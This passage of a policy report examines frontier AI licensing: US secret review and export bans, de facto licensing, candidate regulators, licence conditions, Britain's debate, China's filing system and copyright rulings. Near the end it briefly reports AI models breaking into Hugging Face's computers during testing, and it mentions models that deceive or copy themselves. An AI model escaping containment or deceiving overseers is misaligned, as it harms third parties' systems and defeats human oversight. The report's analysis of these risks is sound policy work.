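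The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This exempts open-weight developers from conditions that many could not meet, but review before release matters most for open models because nobody can recall them afterwards. The exclusion makes sense only while the best open models are clearly less dangerous than the best closed ones.

Some of the secrecy is also hard to justify. The executive order allows a classified test because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to pass them, and a foreign government might learn from them what American officials fear. But officials could publish who must decide, how long a review may take and roughly which companies should apply without revealing what is in the test. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked for the reasons for the secrecy. Semafor also reported worries in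 the industry that companies left out of the meetings might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal offices on 1 September. In its complaint, Protect Democracy (2026) objects that the government is applying the framework "in secret, pursuant to unknown legal authorities".

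More than two dozen organisations made a similar complaint to the President on 9 September, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They argued that secrecy favours the largest developers, which know the rules because they helped to write them. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts of the White House AI framework. The signatories included conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity and consumer groups such as Public Citizen, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

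At the end of September, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a separate White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The framework itself was still secret on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*). The White House does not appear to have released it since.

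### Whether this was de facto licensing

*What Should Be Done*, a post published on 26 June 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the June executive order was really creating an involuntary licensing system, and that the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute used the phrase "de facto licensing regime" in August. The left-leaning Center for American Progress makes the fullest version of the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It accepts that no single step amounted to licensing, but argues that the steps together did, because the government's treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer.

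A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official also said that the executive order bars mandatory licensing. That claim overstates the order's disclaimer, which applies only to one section.

The denial does not fit Anthropic's case. Lutnick had expressly required a licence for foreign access. When the restriction ended, he wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If the order was lawful, this was a real export licence requirement, with penalties for violations. The requirement was "de facto" only for Americans, who lost access although the order did not forbid them to use the models.

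For GPT-5.6 the official was right about the law, since no known order required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had planned an immediate public launch, and it knew what had happened to Anthropic. Suppose it expected the 13-day delay that it got and cared only about days lost. If refusing risked an 18-day ban, accepting the delay was the better choice only if OpenAI thought a ban at least 72% likely. However, the ban on Fable still had no end date on 26 June, which made the implicit threat stronger because OpenAI could fear a longer ban. If it feared a 90-day ban, a 15% chance would have been enough to make accepting the delay the better choice.

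The evidence that a licensing system continued after July is weaker. Companies may accept voluntary review because they want the government's advice or hope that approval will reassure customers. There is no public example of the government punishing a developer for declining the August framework, and the open models it excludes face no review at all. "De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July. Whether it also describes the framework depends on what would happen to a large developer that released a powerful closed model without first submitting it for review.

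### What a licensing statute would have supplied

In their letter of 18 June, the House members asked 12 questions, including what standard the department had applied, what evidence it had, and who could restore access and when. A licence applicant would normally expect to find the answers to many of these questions in the law.

| | Under a well-written licensing statute | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
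| Criteria | Published rules on which models need a licence and what they must satisfy | A classified test and a secret framework, reportedly without clear definitions |
| Reasons | A written explanation of each refusal or suspension, with the main evidence | For Anthropic, a stated risk of foreign military use, without details; for OpenAI, no published decision |
| Deadlines | A time limit for each decision and for temporary restrictions | A ban "until further notice" and no published limit on the GPT-5.6 preview |
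| Appeal | A hearing, then review by a court | No hearing before the ban, and a customer's lawsuit that ended without a ruling |

There was no appeal partly because the government chose to act under export law. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on court review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, but it is much harder to argue that they misjudged the evidence. Anthropic's best argument was that weaker models could do the same thing, which is a claim about the evidence.

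The government could have followed a better procedure without a new statute. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary control for every model that has them. Other developers would then know whether the control covered their models, and officials would find it harder to single out a company they disliked. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could use secret approvals to favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or to give one political party early access to a model before an election. It does not allege that either has happened.

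Third parties had no formal role in these decisions. A hospital could not submit evidence about the risk that GPT-5.6 posed to its computers, or challenge the decision to clear the model. Organisations that had relied on Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems could not object before they lost access to it. Congress could include such rights in a licensing statute, though the statute would not create them automatically.

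The informal method was fast. Lutnick restricted Fable three days after its release and lifted the restriction 18 days later, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days before any court reviewed the evidence. If the flaw had been as serious as Sacks said, a long hearing before the ban would have left the public exposed. A statute could avoid that delay by letting officials act first and requiring them to produce their evidence within days. Anthropic could then have shown an independent decision-maker its comparison with other models while the ban was still in force.

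## Who should hold the licensing power

A licensing law has to specify who grants, refuses and suspends licences. American proposals would give all or part of this power to a new cabinet department, an existing department, an independent commission, a court or approved private bodies. China relies on a state regulator, the Cyberspace Administration.

The licensing authority needs enough technical knowledge to judge a developer's evidence. It should be able to resist pressure from politicians and AI companies, and it should answer to courts and the legislature. These aims conflict because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies, and officials are harder to hold accountable if nobody can dismiss them.

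| Candidate | Technical knowledge | Independence from ministers | Independence from industry | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cabinet department | Must recruit from nothing | Very little | Fair, if it does not also promote AI | Strong: Congress can question its head and courts can review its decisions |
| Existing department | Some already in place | Very little | Weak if it promotes or buys AI | Strong, though AI competes with its other work for attention |
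| Independent commission | Must recruit, but can specialise | Now weak in the United States; could be strong elsewhere | Depends on its funding and on where its staff go next | Strong |
| Court | Little of its own | Strong | Strong | Appeals to higher courts, but little control by the legislature |
| Approved private bodies | Potentially the best | Fairly strong | Weak if developers choose and pay them | Weak unless the state audits them |

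### Departments and commissions

The Department of Artificial Intelligence that Sanders and Casar propose could concentrate on AI alone. But their bill would pause advanced AI until the department was fully staffed, so slow hiring would prolong the pause.

Other bills rely on departments that already have some of the expertise. The FRONTIER Act would give the role to the Commerce Department, where CAISI tests models and another bureau licenses exports. That bureau's control list has more than 3,000 items, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. But its experience with licences does not necessarily mean it knows AI well. When the institute wrote, the bureau had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994.

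S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, would give the job to the Energy Department, whose laboratories have expertise in nuclear weapons and can run classified tests. The bill leaves open who should do the job permanently, since the department would have to give Congress a plan suggesting any changes needed, such as a new office or agency. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the job to Homeland Security, which includes the federal cybersecurity agency.

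*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have the Energy laboratories, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies pool their expertise to agree on hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each level. This is a sensible way to write standards but a poor way to issue licences, because applicants need to know who can grant a licence and courts need to know whose decision they are reviewing.

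The independent body that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023 would once have offered more protection from politics. Members of American commissions typically serve fixed terms and come from both parties, and by law the president could usually dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect or misconduct. Then, in June 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about President Trump's firing of a Federal Trade Commission member. Gadinis (2026) writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House.

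Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, concludes that no federal AI regulator can be independent. He applies this to the Sanders plan, to Senator John Thune's proposal for an office that could block a model's release, and to a Treasury plan for an industry body that would report to a Treasury official. A commission would still have some advantages over a single secretary, because its members must vote and can publish dissents, though a president who can fire the dissenters can eventually get the desired result.

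Gadinis instead proposes that an independent board write safety standards and that auditors check whether companies meet them, as in accounting. The accounting profession set up an international standards committee in 1973. In 2001 the committee became a board whose members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew their salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has had the power to veto appointments to the board, but no other power over it.

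The arrangement is a good model for writing standards independently. But by Gadinis's own account, the profession reformed its committee because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise the committee's rules until it did. Securities regulators also enforce accounting standards against companies. An AI standards board would likewise need a public authority to recognise and enforce its standards, and in the United States the president would probably control that authority.

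### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States once had a single agency both promote and license a dangerous technology. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to put atomic energy under civilian control. In 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the industry and keeping it safe.

The two duties soon came into conflict. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, on Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's own safety advisers said there was not enough evidence that it could run there without danger to the public. The AEC, which was eager for private companies to build reactors, issued a construction permit anyway and at first refused to publish the advice.

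Labour unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961, partly because the company would have to prove the reactor safe before getting a licence to operate it. The company later got that licence. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though without a dangerous release of radiation.

The AEC had put its regulatory staff under a separate director in 1961, but the same commissioners still oversaw both promotion and safety. In 1974 Congress abolished the agency. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, while another agency, which soon became part of the Energy Department, took over research, development and weapons. Congress also gave the NRC its own research office so it would not depend on the promoters of nuclear power for technical evidence.

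After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a presidential commission found that the AEC's habit of promoting nuclear power had survived the split and still influenced the NRC, which had inherited many AEC staff. The commission also thought the NRC lacked clear leadership, so it recommended replacing the agency's five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. Independence from ministers can therefore make an agency harder to manage well.

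A regulator with no duty to promote an industry can also become too cautious, since the public blames it for accidents but rarely for delaying useful projects. The NRC approved no new power reactors between 1978 and 2012, but this is weak evidence of excessive caution because high costs and low demand meant that almost nobody applied during most of that period.

The AEC's history suggests that a separate AI office inside a department is not enough if the department's head also promotes AI. The FRONTIER Act would put its new under secretary in Commerce, which helps American companies sell AI abroad, an arrangement that resembles the AEC after 1961. S. 2938 would give AI testing to the Energy Department, which grew out of the part of the AEC that Congress took licensing away from. That history matters less while the department only tests models and writes reports, but it would be a good reason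 not to let it issue licences later.

A department that buys AI has another conflict of interest. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*. A department that uses a model every day may be reluctant to suspend it. It could also threaten a company's licence to get better contract terms. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how bitter relations between buyer and supplier can become. The military could still advise on weapons risks, but a body with its own head, staff and budget should decide on the licence.

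### A court acting on an agency's application

Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a court is more independent than any ordinary federal agency, because the president can't dismiss a judge. Judges also explain their decisions, and the losing side can usually appeal.

A judge knows little about AI, though, and would depend on experts chosen by the department and the developer. A court also can't look for dangers on its own initiative, so if a president told the department to leave a favoured company alone, no application would reach the judge.

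Courts are even less suited to issuing routine licences. The US Constitution limits federal courts to deciding actual legal disputes. In 1930 the Supreme Court refused to review a lower court's decision about a radio licence because it considered the lower court's role administrative rather than judicial. Courts are therefore better suited to checking a licensing authority than to replacing it.

### Regulatory markets

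In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that the state license private regulators, which would regulate AI companies. They set out an earlier version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies these regulators would oversee.

They want to solve two problems at once. Governments lack the technical skill to turn a broad aim, such as "safe AI", into precise tests. Industry bodies have the skill, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk or unfairness the public should accept. Hadfield and Clark would leave decisions about aims to governments and decisions about methods to private regulators, as follows:

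1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve it.
3. The government requires each AI company to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The company can choose among regulators and switch between them.
4. The regulator sets requirements, monitors the company and can impose fines.
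5. The government audits the results and can restrict, suspend or revoke a regulator's licence.

The regulators would compete on price and efficiency but not on strictness, because all would have to achieve the outcome the government set. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition would attract investment in better methods, such as AI systems that continuously check other AI systems. Several countries could license the same regulator while keeping their own standards, so a company might satisfy many governments with one set of tests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws heavily on their idea, would also leave most of the work to competing private bodies.

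The scheme works best when governments can measure the outcome. Officials can count car crashes and see whether one regulator's clients have too many. They can't do this for biological attacks, because the goal is to have none, and a careful regulator and a careless one would have the same record until the first attack. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a group of experts judge whether a regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. This is reasonable, but the government would then be judging methods again instead of outcomes, and would need much of the expertise it was hoping to get from the regulators.

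The threat of losing a licence also has to be strong enough to deter leniency. Suppose a private regulator could earn an extra $30 million by going easy on its clients, and its licence is worth $200 million. If officials retested one in 10 of the models it had approved, and revoked the licence whenever they found a lenient decision, a single lenient approval would carry a 10% chance of losing the licence. The expected loss would be $20 million, which is less than the $30 million gain. To deter leniency, the chance of losing the licence would have to be more than 15%. Officials could retest every frontier model, since there are so few, but then the private regulator would save them little work.

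The small number of frontier developers also weakens competition between regulators. Hadfield and Clark accept that a market would be difficult to sustain if only two or three companies built a particular kind of AI. With six developers and three regulators, the average regulator would have two clients and could lose half its income by offending one, so a large developer would have more power over its regulator than the regulator had over it.

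Hadfield and Clark give two examples of failed private oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies judged the safety of investments without formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their mistakes. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the FAA relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to supervise that work properly. Hadfield and Clark conclude that governments would have to spend heavily on auditing private regulators, and admit that their scheme can't make up for a lack of political will.

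Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which organised the September letter against the secret White House framework, would give the government a larger role. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no mature private market for checking AI companies exists yet, so the government must do this work first. Approved private firms could gradually take over if a healthy market develops. But the government must always keep the authority to act when they fail, and "no arrangement of private assurers" could replace it.

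Hadfield and Clark also want a powerful government, but theirs would mainly act against the private regulator. Revoking the regulator's licence does not by itself stop a dangerous model, and the developer may need weeks to find another regulator. ARI would let the government restrict the model directly under clear rules. This power seems necessary for any harm that could spread within days. The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches by having private verifiers inspect developers and letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders.

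Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed another private body in July 2026. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers with industry funding and SEC supervision. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States. If the body could then refuse a release, it would in effect be licensing models.

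The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding of an AI regulator to the credit rating system. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public representatives a majority on its board, but those representatives can develop interests of their own. Having one regulator examine all the leading models would let officials compare them, but the regulator would also hold secrets from every leading developer. That would make it a prime target for spies, and one successful theft could expose all the models.

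### The debate in Britain

Britain has no licensing law for frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with the companies' voluntary cooperation but can't order a company to do anything.

Parliament has pressed the government to go further. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, one speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, as calling the government's approach "chronically insufficient" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but nobody coordinates their work. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee wants a new oversight body with real powers over the entire AI supply chain. The committee's concerns include discrimination and privacy, so the body would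 have a much broader job than licensing a few frontier developers.

A committee of MPs dealt with frontier AI more directly on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. It also says that AISI "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when it disagrees with AISI about safety. These findings point towards a separate regulator with legal power to halt models. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide how much risk society should accept.

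There is a good argument for keeping AISI separate from the regulator, since a company may show more to researchers who can't punish it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making AISI an independent technical body and opposes turning it into a regulator. ControlAI would make AISI the regulator, under the science department. That would give the power to the body that already has the expertise, and a legal right to inspect models would make it less dependent on companies' goodwill. But the regulator would then answer to a department that also wants the AI industry to grow, which was the AEC's problem. A separate regulator with a legal right to AISI's advice would avoid this, provided it had enough experts of its own to understand the advice.

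The government has not accepted the need for a new regulator. In a September letter to the MPs' committee, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Later that month he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary energy and data centres and because copyright law made training a frontier model illegal.

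A lawyer quoted by Breese said this overstated English law, since a developer can train on licensed material and copyright owners usually enforce their rights through private lawsuits. The argument also does not cover models built abroad and sold in Britain. The committee points out that American and Chinese companies, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could stop such a company from offering a model to British customers but would have much less influence over how the company trains it.

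The prime minister, Andy Burnham, was more worried when he spoke to MPs on 30 November (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He proposed four principles for international discussion: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. For verification, independent experts would check developers' safety work, perhaps from inside the companies. The principles do not specify who would employ these experts, or who could stop a model if its developer ignored the experts.

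### Capture by companies and by politicians

Companies can capture an authority without bribing anyone, through what Hadfield and Clark mention as lobbying, professional friendships and regulators' dependence on the industry for information. Politicians can capture it by dismissing its leaders, cutting its budget or telling it which companies to favour. A safeguard against one kind of capture can make the other worse. For example, an authority that ministers can't control may grow too close to the companies it meets every week.

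Fixed terms are the traditional way to protect regulators from politicians. If commissioners' terms end in different years, a new government can't immediately replace them all. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can still set terms for an AI commission but may not be able to stop the president from ending them early. Britain has no such constitutional obstacle, so Parliament could let ministers remove a regulator's head only for serious misconduct. Limiting officials to one term would also help, because those who can't be reappointed have less reason to please the politicians who appoint them.

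A licensing authority's funding can expose it to pressure from both politicians and the companies it licenses. A levy on those companies makes the authority less dependent on the annual budget, but it should be compulsory, and companies should not be able to choose who inspects them. Issuers of investments, by contrast, could take their business from one credit rating agency to another. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges fees that cover most of its budget, and a nuclear plant can't switch to another regulator. But Congress still approves the NRC's spending, so the fees don't make it independent of politicians.

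The Council on Foreign Relations would let industry money fund only shared testing equipment, not the people who define "safe". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either test their own models or choose who does. Either plan would make it harder for a developer to reward leniency.

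An authority that must publish its reasons will find it harder to do favours. If it suspends one company's model, rivals and courts can ask why it left a similar model alone. That question was hard to pursue in 2026, when the US government kept its framework secret. The authority could show secret evidence about weapons to a judge instead of publishing it. This requirement is especially valuable in the United States now because it does not depend on protecting officials from dismissal.

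Limits on job moves are meant to stop officials from favouring a company they supervise in the hope of a well-paid job there later. US law already bars some senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave the government, from working for a bank they examined. Similar limits would matter even more for examiners stationed inside AI companies, who would work beside their possible future employers every day. The NRC also limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one nuclear plant.

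AI experts are scarce, and a long ban could discourage them from joining the authority. The authority could pay them during the ban. If 10 examiners left each year and each received $250,000 for a year's wait, this would cost $2.5 million a year, about 0.1% of what a developer earns from a model that makes $2 billion a year.

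## Which legal duties a licence can impose

A licensing authority can enforce only the duties that the law and the licence contain. Most possible conditions concern the safety of the model, the security of its weights and test environments, the fitness of the company and its managers, or compliance with laws that apply to everyone. A licence can also require insurance, which mainly serves to compensate victims.

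### Four kinds of condition

| Condition | What the company must show | When | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the model | Test results for dangerous abilities, and safeguards that work | At set points in training, before release and regularly afterwards | Repeat some of the tests and add others that the company has not seen |
| Security of weights and test environments | Limits on access, precautions against disloyal staff, and barriers around models under test | Before training, and before each risky test | Try to get past the barriers, and compare access logs with the list of authorised staff |
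| Fitness of the company and its managers | Honest and competent people in named posts, with enough money and staff to work safely | On application, and whenever an important post changes hands | Interview the managers and trace what they did about past alarms |
| Compliance with general law | Lawful sources of data, a legal basis for using personal information, and no break-ins to other people's computers | Before data go into training, and for as long as the licence lasts | Trace a sample of the data to its sources, and follow court judgments and complaints |

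A safety condition can require a company to run a test or to reach a particular result. Smith would require a developer to prove both that it ran rigorous tests and that its model behaves safely. An inspector can confirm from records that a test took place. A required result protects the public better but gives the developer a reason to choose easy test questions, so the authority should set some itself. *Certified Safe* suggests estimating a model's abilities at checkpoints during training to see how predictable its progress is. If a model was far more capable than its developer had forecast, the authority would have a reason to halt training before the model failed any test.

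Security is easier to inspect. Smith's list includes secure buildings and hardware, controls on who can access the model, and programmes to detect disloyal employees. ControlAI would forbid any system that could reach outside networks in a way the regulator considered unsafe, even if the developer had authorised the connection. An inspector could run a harmless program inside the test environment to see whether it can reach the internet.

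British banking offers a model for conditions on managers. Since 2016, regulators have had to approve people before they take the most senior posts at a bank, and each of these managers has a written statement of responsibilities. An AI licence could require one named manager to answer for containment, so that inspectors would know whom to question after an alarm. The grounds for rejecting a manager should be concrete, such as past fraud or false statements to officials, because an authority with a general power to judge character could use it to exclude people it disliked.

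### A condition to obey the law

A licence can require the company to obey specific general laws or all of them. Nevada comes close to the broader approach with casinos. Its gambling regulators can discipline them for breaking any federal, state or local law that concerns their operations. A condition like this would make any breach by an AI developer a possible ground for losing its licence.

The main argument for the condition is that companies can treat fines as a cost. If unlawful use of personal data earns a developer $400 million and the largest possible fine is $100 million, a developer that cares only about money will pay the fine and carry on. It can't treat losing its licence in the same way, because it would lose its lawful income too. The condition also covers misconduct that the licence's drafters didn't foresee.

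But large companies often break minor rules. Suppose a developer has 500 separate legal duties and a 99% chance of complying with each in a given year. The chance that it breaks at least one is more than 99%. The authority would therefore nearly always have a ground for revoking the licence, and could choose which companies to pursue, including any that the government disliked.

The condition also gives a careful company little idea of what to do. The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *San Francisco v. EPA* (2025), a case about sewage permits. The Environmental Protection Agency had made the city responsible for the quality of the water it discharged into. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Clean Water Act did not allow this and that the agency had to tell the city what steps to take. The ruling interprets only that statute, but its reasoning also supports writing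 specific duties into AI licences.

Critics also object that a company fined for an offence is punished twice if it then loses its licence. A legislature that sets a $10 million fine has presumably decided how serious the offence is, and losing a business that earns $2 billion a year is a far larger penalty. American constitutional law gives companies little protection against a second penalty. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court let prosecutors charge bankers whom a regulator had already fined and barred from banking. A regulator can also argue that it revokes a licence to protect the public, not to punish. This argument is convincing when the offence suggests that the company will run its models dangerously, but not when the company has filed its taxes late.

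Finally, the authority might have to decide questions that belong to courts. In 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed about whether it matters that a developer got its books from pirate sites (*Training on Trial*, 2026). If an authority suspended a developer for infringement and an appeals court later found the conduct lawful, the developer could not recover the months it had lost.

The authority could wait for a judgment. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, has since 1986 normally required a final finding by a court or another agency before it counts a breach of other laws against an applicant. A judgment can take years, however. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, for copyright infringement in 2020, and the appeals court did not rule until September 2026. By then Ross was defunct, according to Law360's *3rd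 Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

Even this broad condition might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The main federal law against hacking generally punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and there is no sign that OpenAI meant its models to break in. A specific duty to contain models during tests would have applied whatever OpenAI intended. A better general condition would list a few relevant laws and apply only to serious or repeated breaches that a court has found or the company has admitted. The authority could act sooner on breaches of specific duties, such as containment and record-keeping, because it is competent to judge those itself.

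### China's filing system

China already attaches many of these duties to permission to offer AI to the public. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers not only to obey all laws and regulations but also to respect "social mores, ethics, and morality" and uphold the Core Socialist Values, the Communist Party's official list of public values. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt companies and research bodies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public.

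Any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials interpret this category broadly, so it includes ordinary chatbots and image generators. In practice, providers must make two filings, an algorithm filing with the central CAC and a separate generative AI filing with its provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026).

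*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out what the assessment should cover. It lists 31 risks in a model's training data and answers, including discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets and infringement of copyright or privacy. Eight of them concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system or harm to the national image. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

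The required mix of questions shows the government's priorities. The bank must contain at least 50 questions for each of the eight risks about socialist values but only 20 for infringement of intellectual property. Another test contains questions that the model should answer on subjects such as China's system and history, so a provider can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether. An earlier version of the standard, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), let the model refuse no more than 5% of these questions.

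The 2024 version also required providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but its list of 31 risks does not include these dangers. A provider could therefore do well on every listed risk without testing for them. The version's rules on responsibility are more useful to other countries. A provider could assess its own service, but its legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the manager in charge of legal compliance all had to sign the report, though one person could sign in two of these roles.

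The duties on data begin with Article 7 of the measures, which requires lawful sources of data and respect for intellectual property. It also requires consent for personal information unless another legal ground applies. The 2025 standard turns these duties into things that an assessor can check:

- For data that the provider collected itself, there must be records of the source, and the provider must respect websites that forbid automated collection.
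- For data that it bought, there must be a valid contract and evidence from the seller about where the data came from.
- For intellectual property, there must be a named manager, whom the assessor interviews, and a way for outsiders to complain.

The assessor samples at least 1,000 items of self-collected data to check the records, then takes 100 of them to see whether any came from a source that forbids collection. A single forbidden item means failure. A sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including a forbidden item if 1% of the data are forbidden, but less than a 10% chance if only 0.1% are. Even 0.1% of a large training set could include many books, so this check works better against careless companies than against ones that hide a small but valuable collection. The standard's translators at Georgetown University also doubt that officials can enforce its stricter duties, given how fiercely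 Chinese AI companies compete.

*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of new filings from the Cyberspace Administration of China, reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed a filing by 31 October 2026. The total was 190 in August 2024. Another 955 applications that use an already filed model had completed a simpler local registration. Products on the market must display the name and number of the model they use, so customers can check that it is on the list.

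Officials added 133 services in September and October. One of them has a human-like personality, and services of this kind have had their own rules since July. Those rules forbid providers to pass users' conversations to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). China may also replace some of these separate rules with a general AI law, which its planning agency wants to speed up, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest by the law firm Merits & Tree.

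Formally, a Chinese filing isn't a licence. The measures treat administrative permits separately and require a provider to have one only if another law does. The filing system developed from the 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms, which let a company file up to 10 working days after launching its service. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang concluded that many AI companies were merely registering. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thought regulators were treating the process more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them.

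The evidence favours Sheehan. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers in 2024 who had guided companies through the process. Before launch, a company gives officials test accounts for its model, and may have to retrain the model several times before they are satisfied. No application formally fails, because the company can always try again, but some companies may keep trying for a long time. The government publishes only successful filings, so nobody can calculate how many it turns away. In Beijing a filing took two months on average by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

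Officials also act against companies that skip the filing process. Unfiled models were one target of a campaign that began in April 2026. By July officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, although Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) does not separate unfiled models from other breaches. Huawei now checks for a filing before it accepts a generative AI product into its app store.

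China in effect licenses AI services offered to the public, but not training or internal use. A company needs official consent before launch, and the authorities can later suspend the service if the company commits a serious breach or refuses to correct one. The system shows that an authority can process many applications and that data duties can be specific enough for inspectors to check. But Chinese officials also apply political tests through the same procedure, and a company that wants its product on the market has little opportunity to resist them.

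### Copyright law after the 2026 rulings

American copyright law lets people copy protected work without permission if the copying is *fair use*, which depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, US courts had not settled whether fair use covers AI training.

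In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, and called it "transformative - spectacularly so". *Anthropic won a fair use hearing that could end up being a defeat* (The Decoder) reports that he rejected that defence for pirated books. *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that he considered training separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated copies in a central library. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, which *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh ‘Fair Use’* (The Law Reporters) describes as the largest known copyright payout in US history.

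In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria did not treat the unlawful source of the books as decisive. He gave more weight to whether large numbers of AI-written books could reduce sales of human-written ones. Neither ruling binds other judges. The Anthropic settlement was approved in July 2026, but a settlement does not set legal precedent.

The most important ruling of 2026 came on 29 September in the Ross case, when the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that training Ross's search tool for lawyers on Thomson Reuters' editorial material was not fair use. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, takes the ruling to mean that training is not fair use wherever people already sell rights to such data or are beginning to. That reading is probably too broad, because Law360 notes that the court made clear this was not a generative AI case. The next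 major test is a group of lawsuits against OpenAI, according to *AI and Copyrights* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that argues training is fair use.

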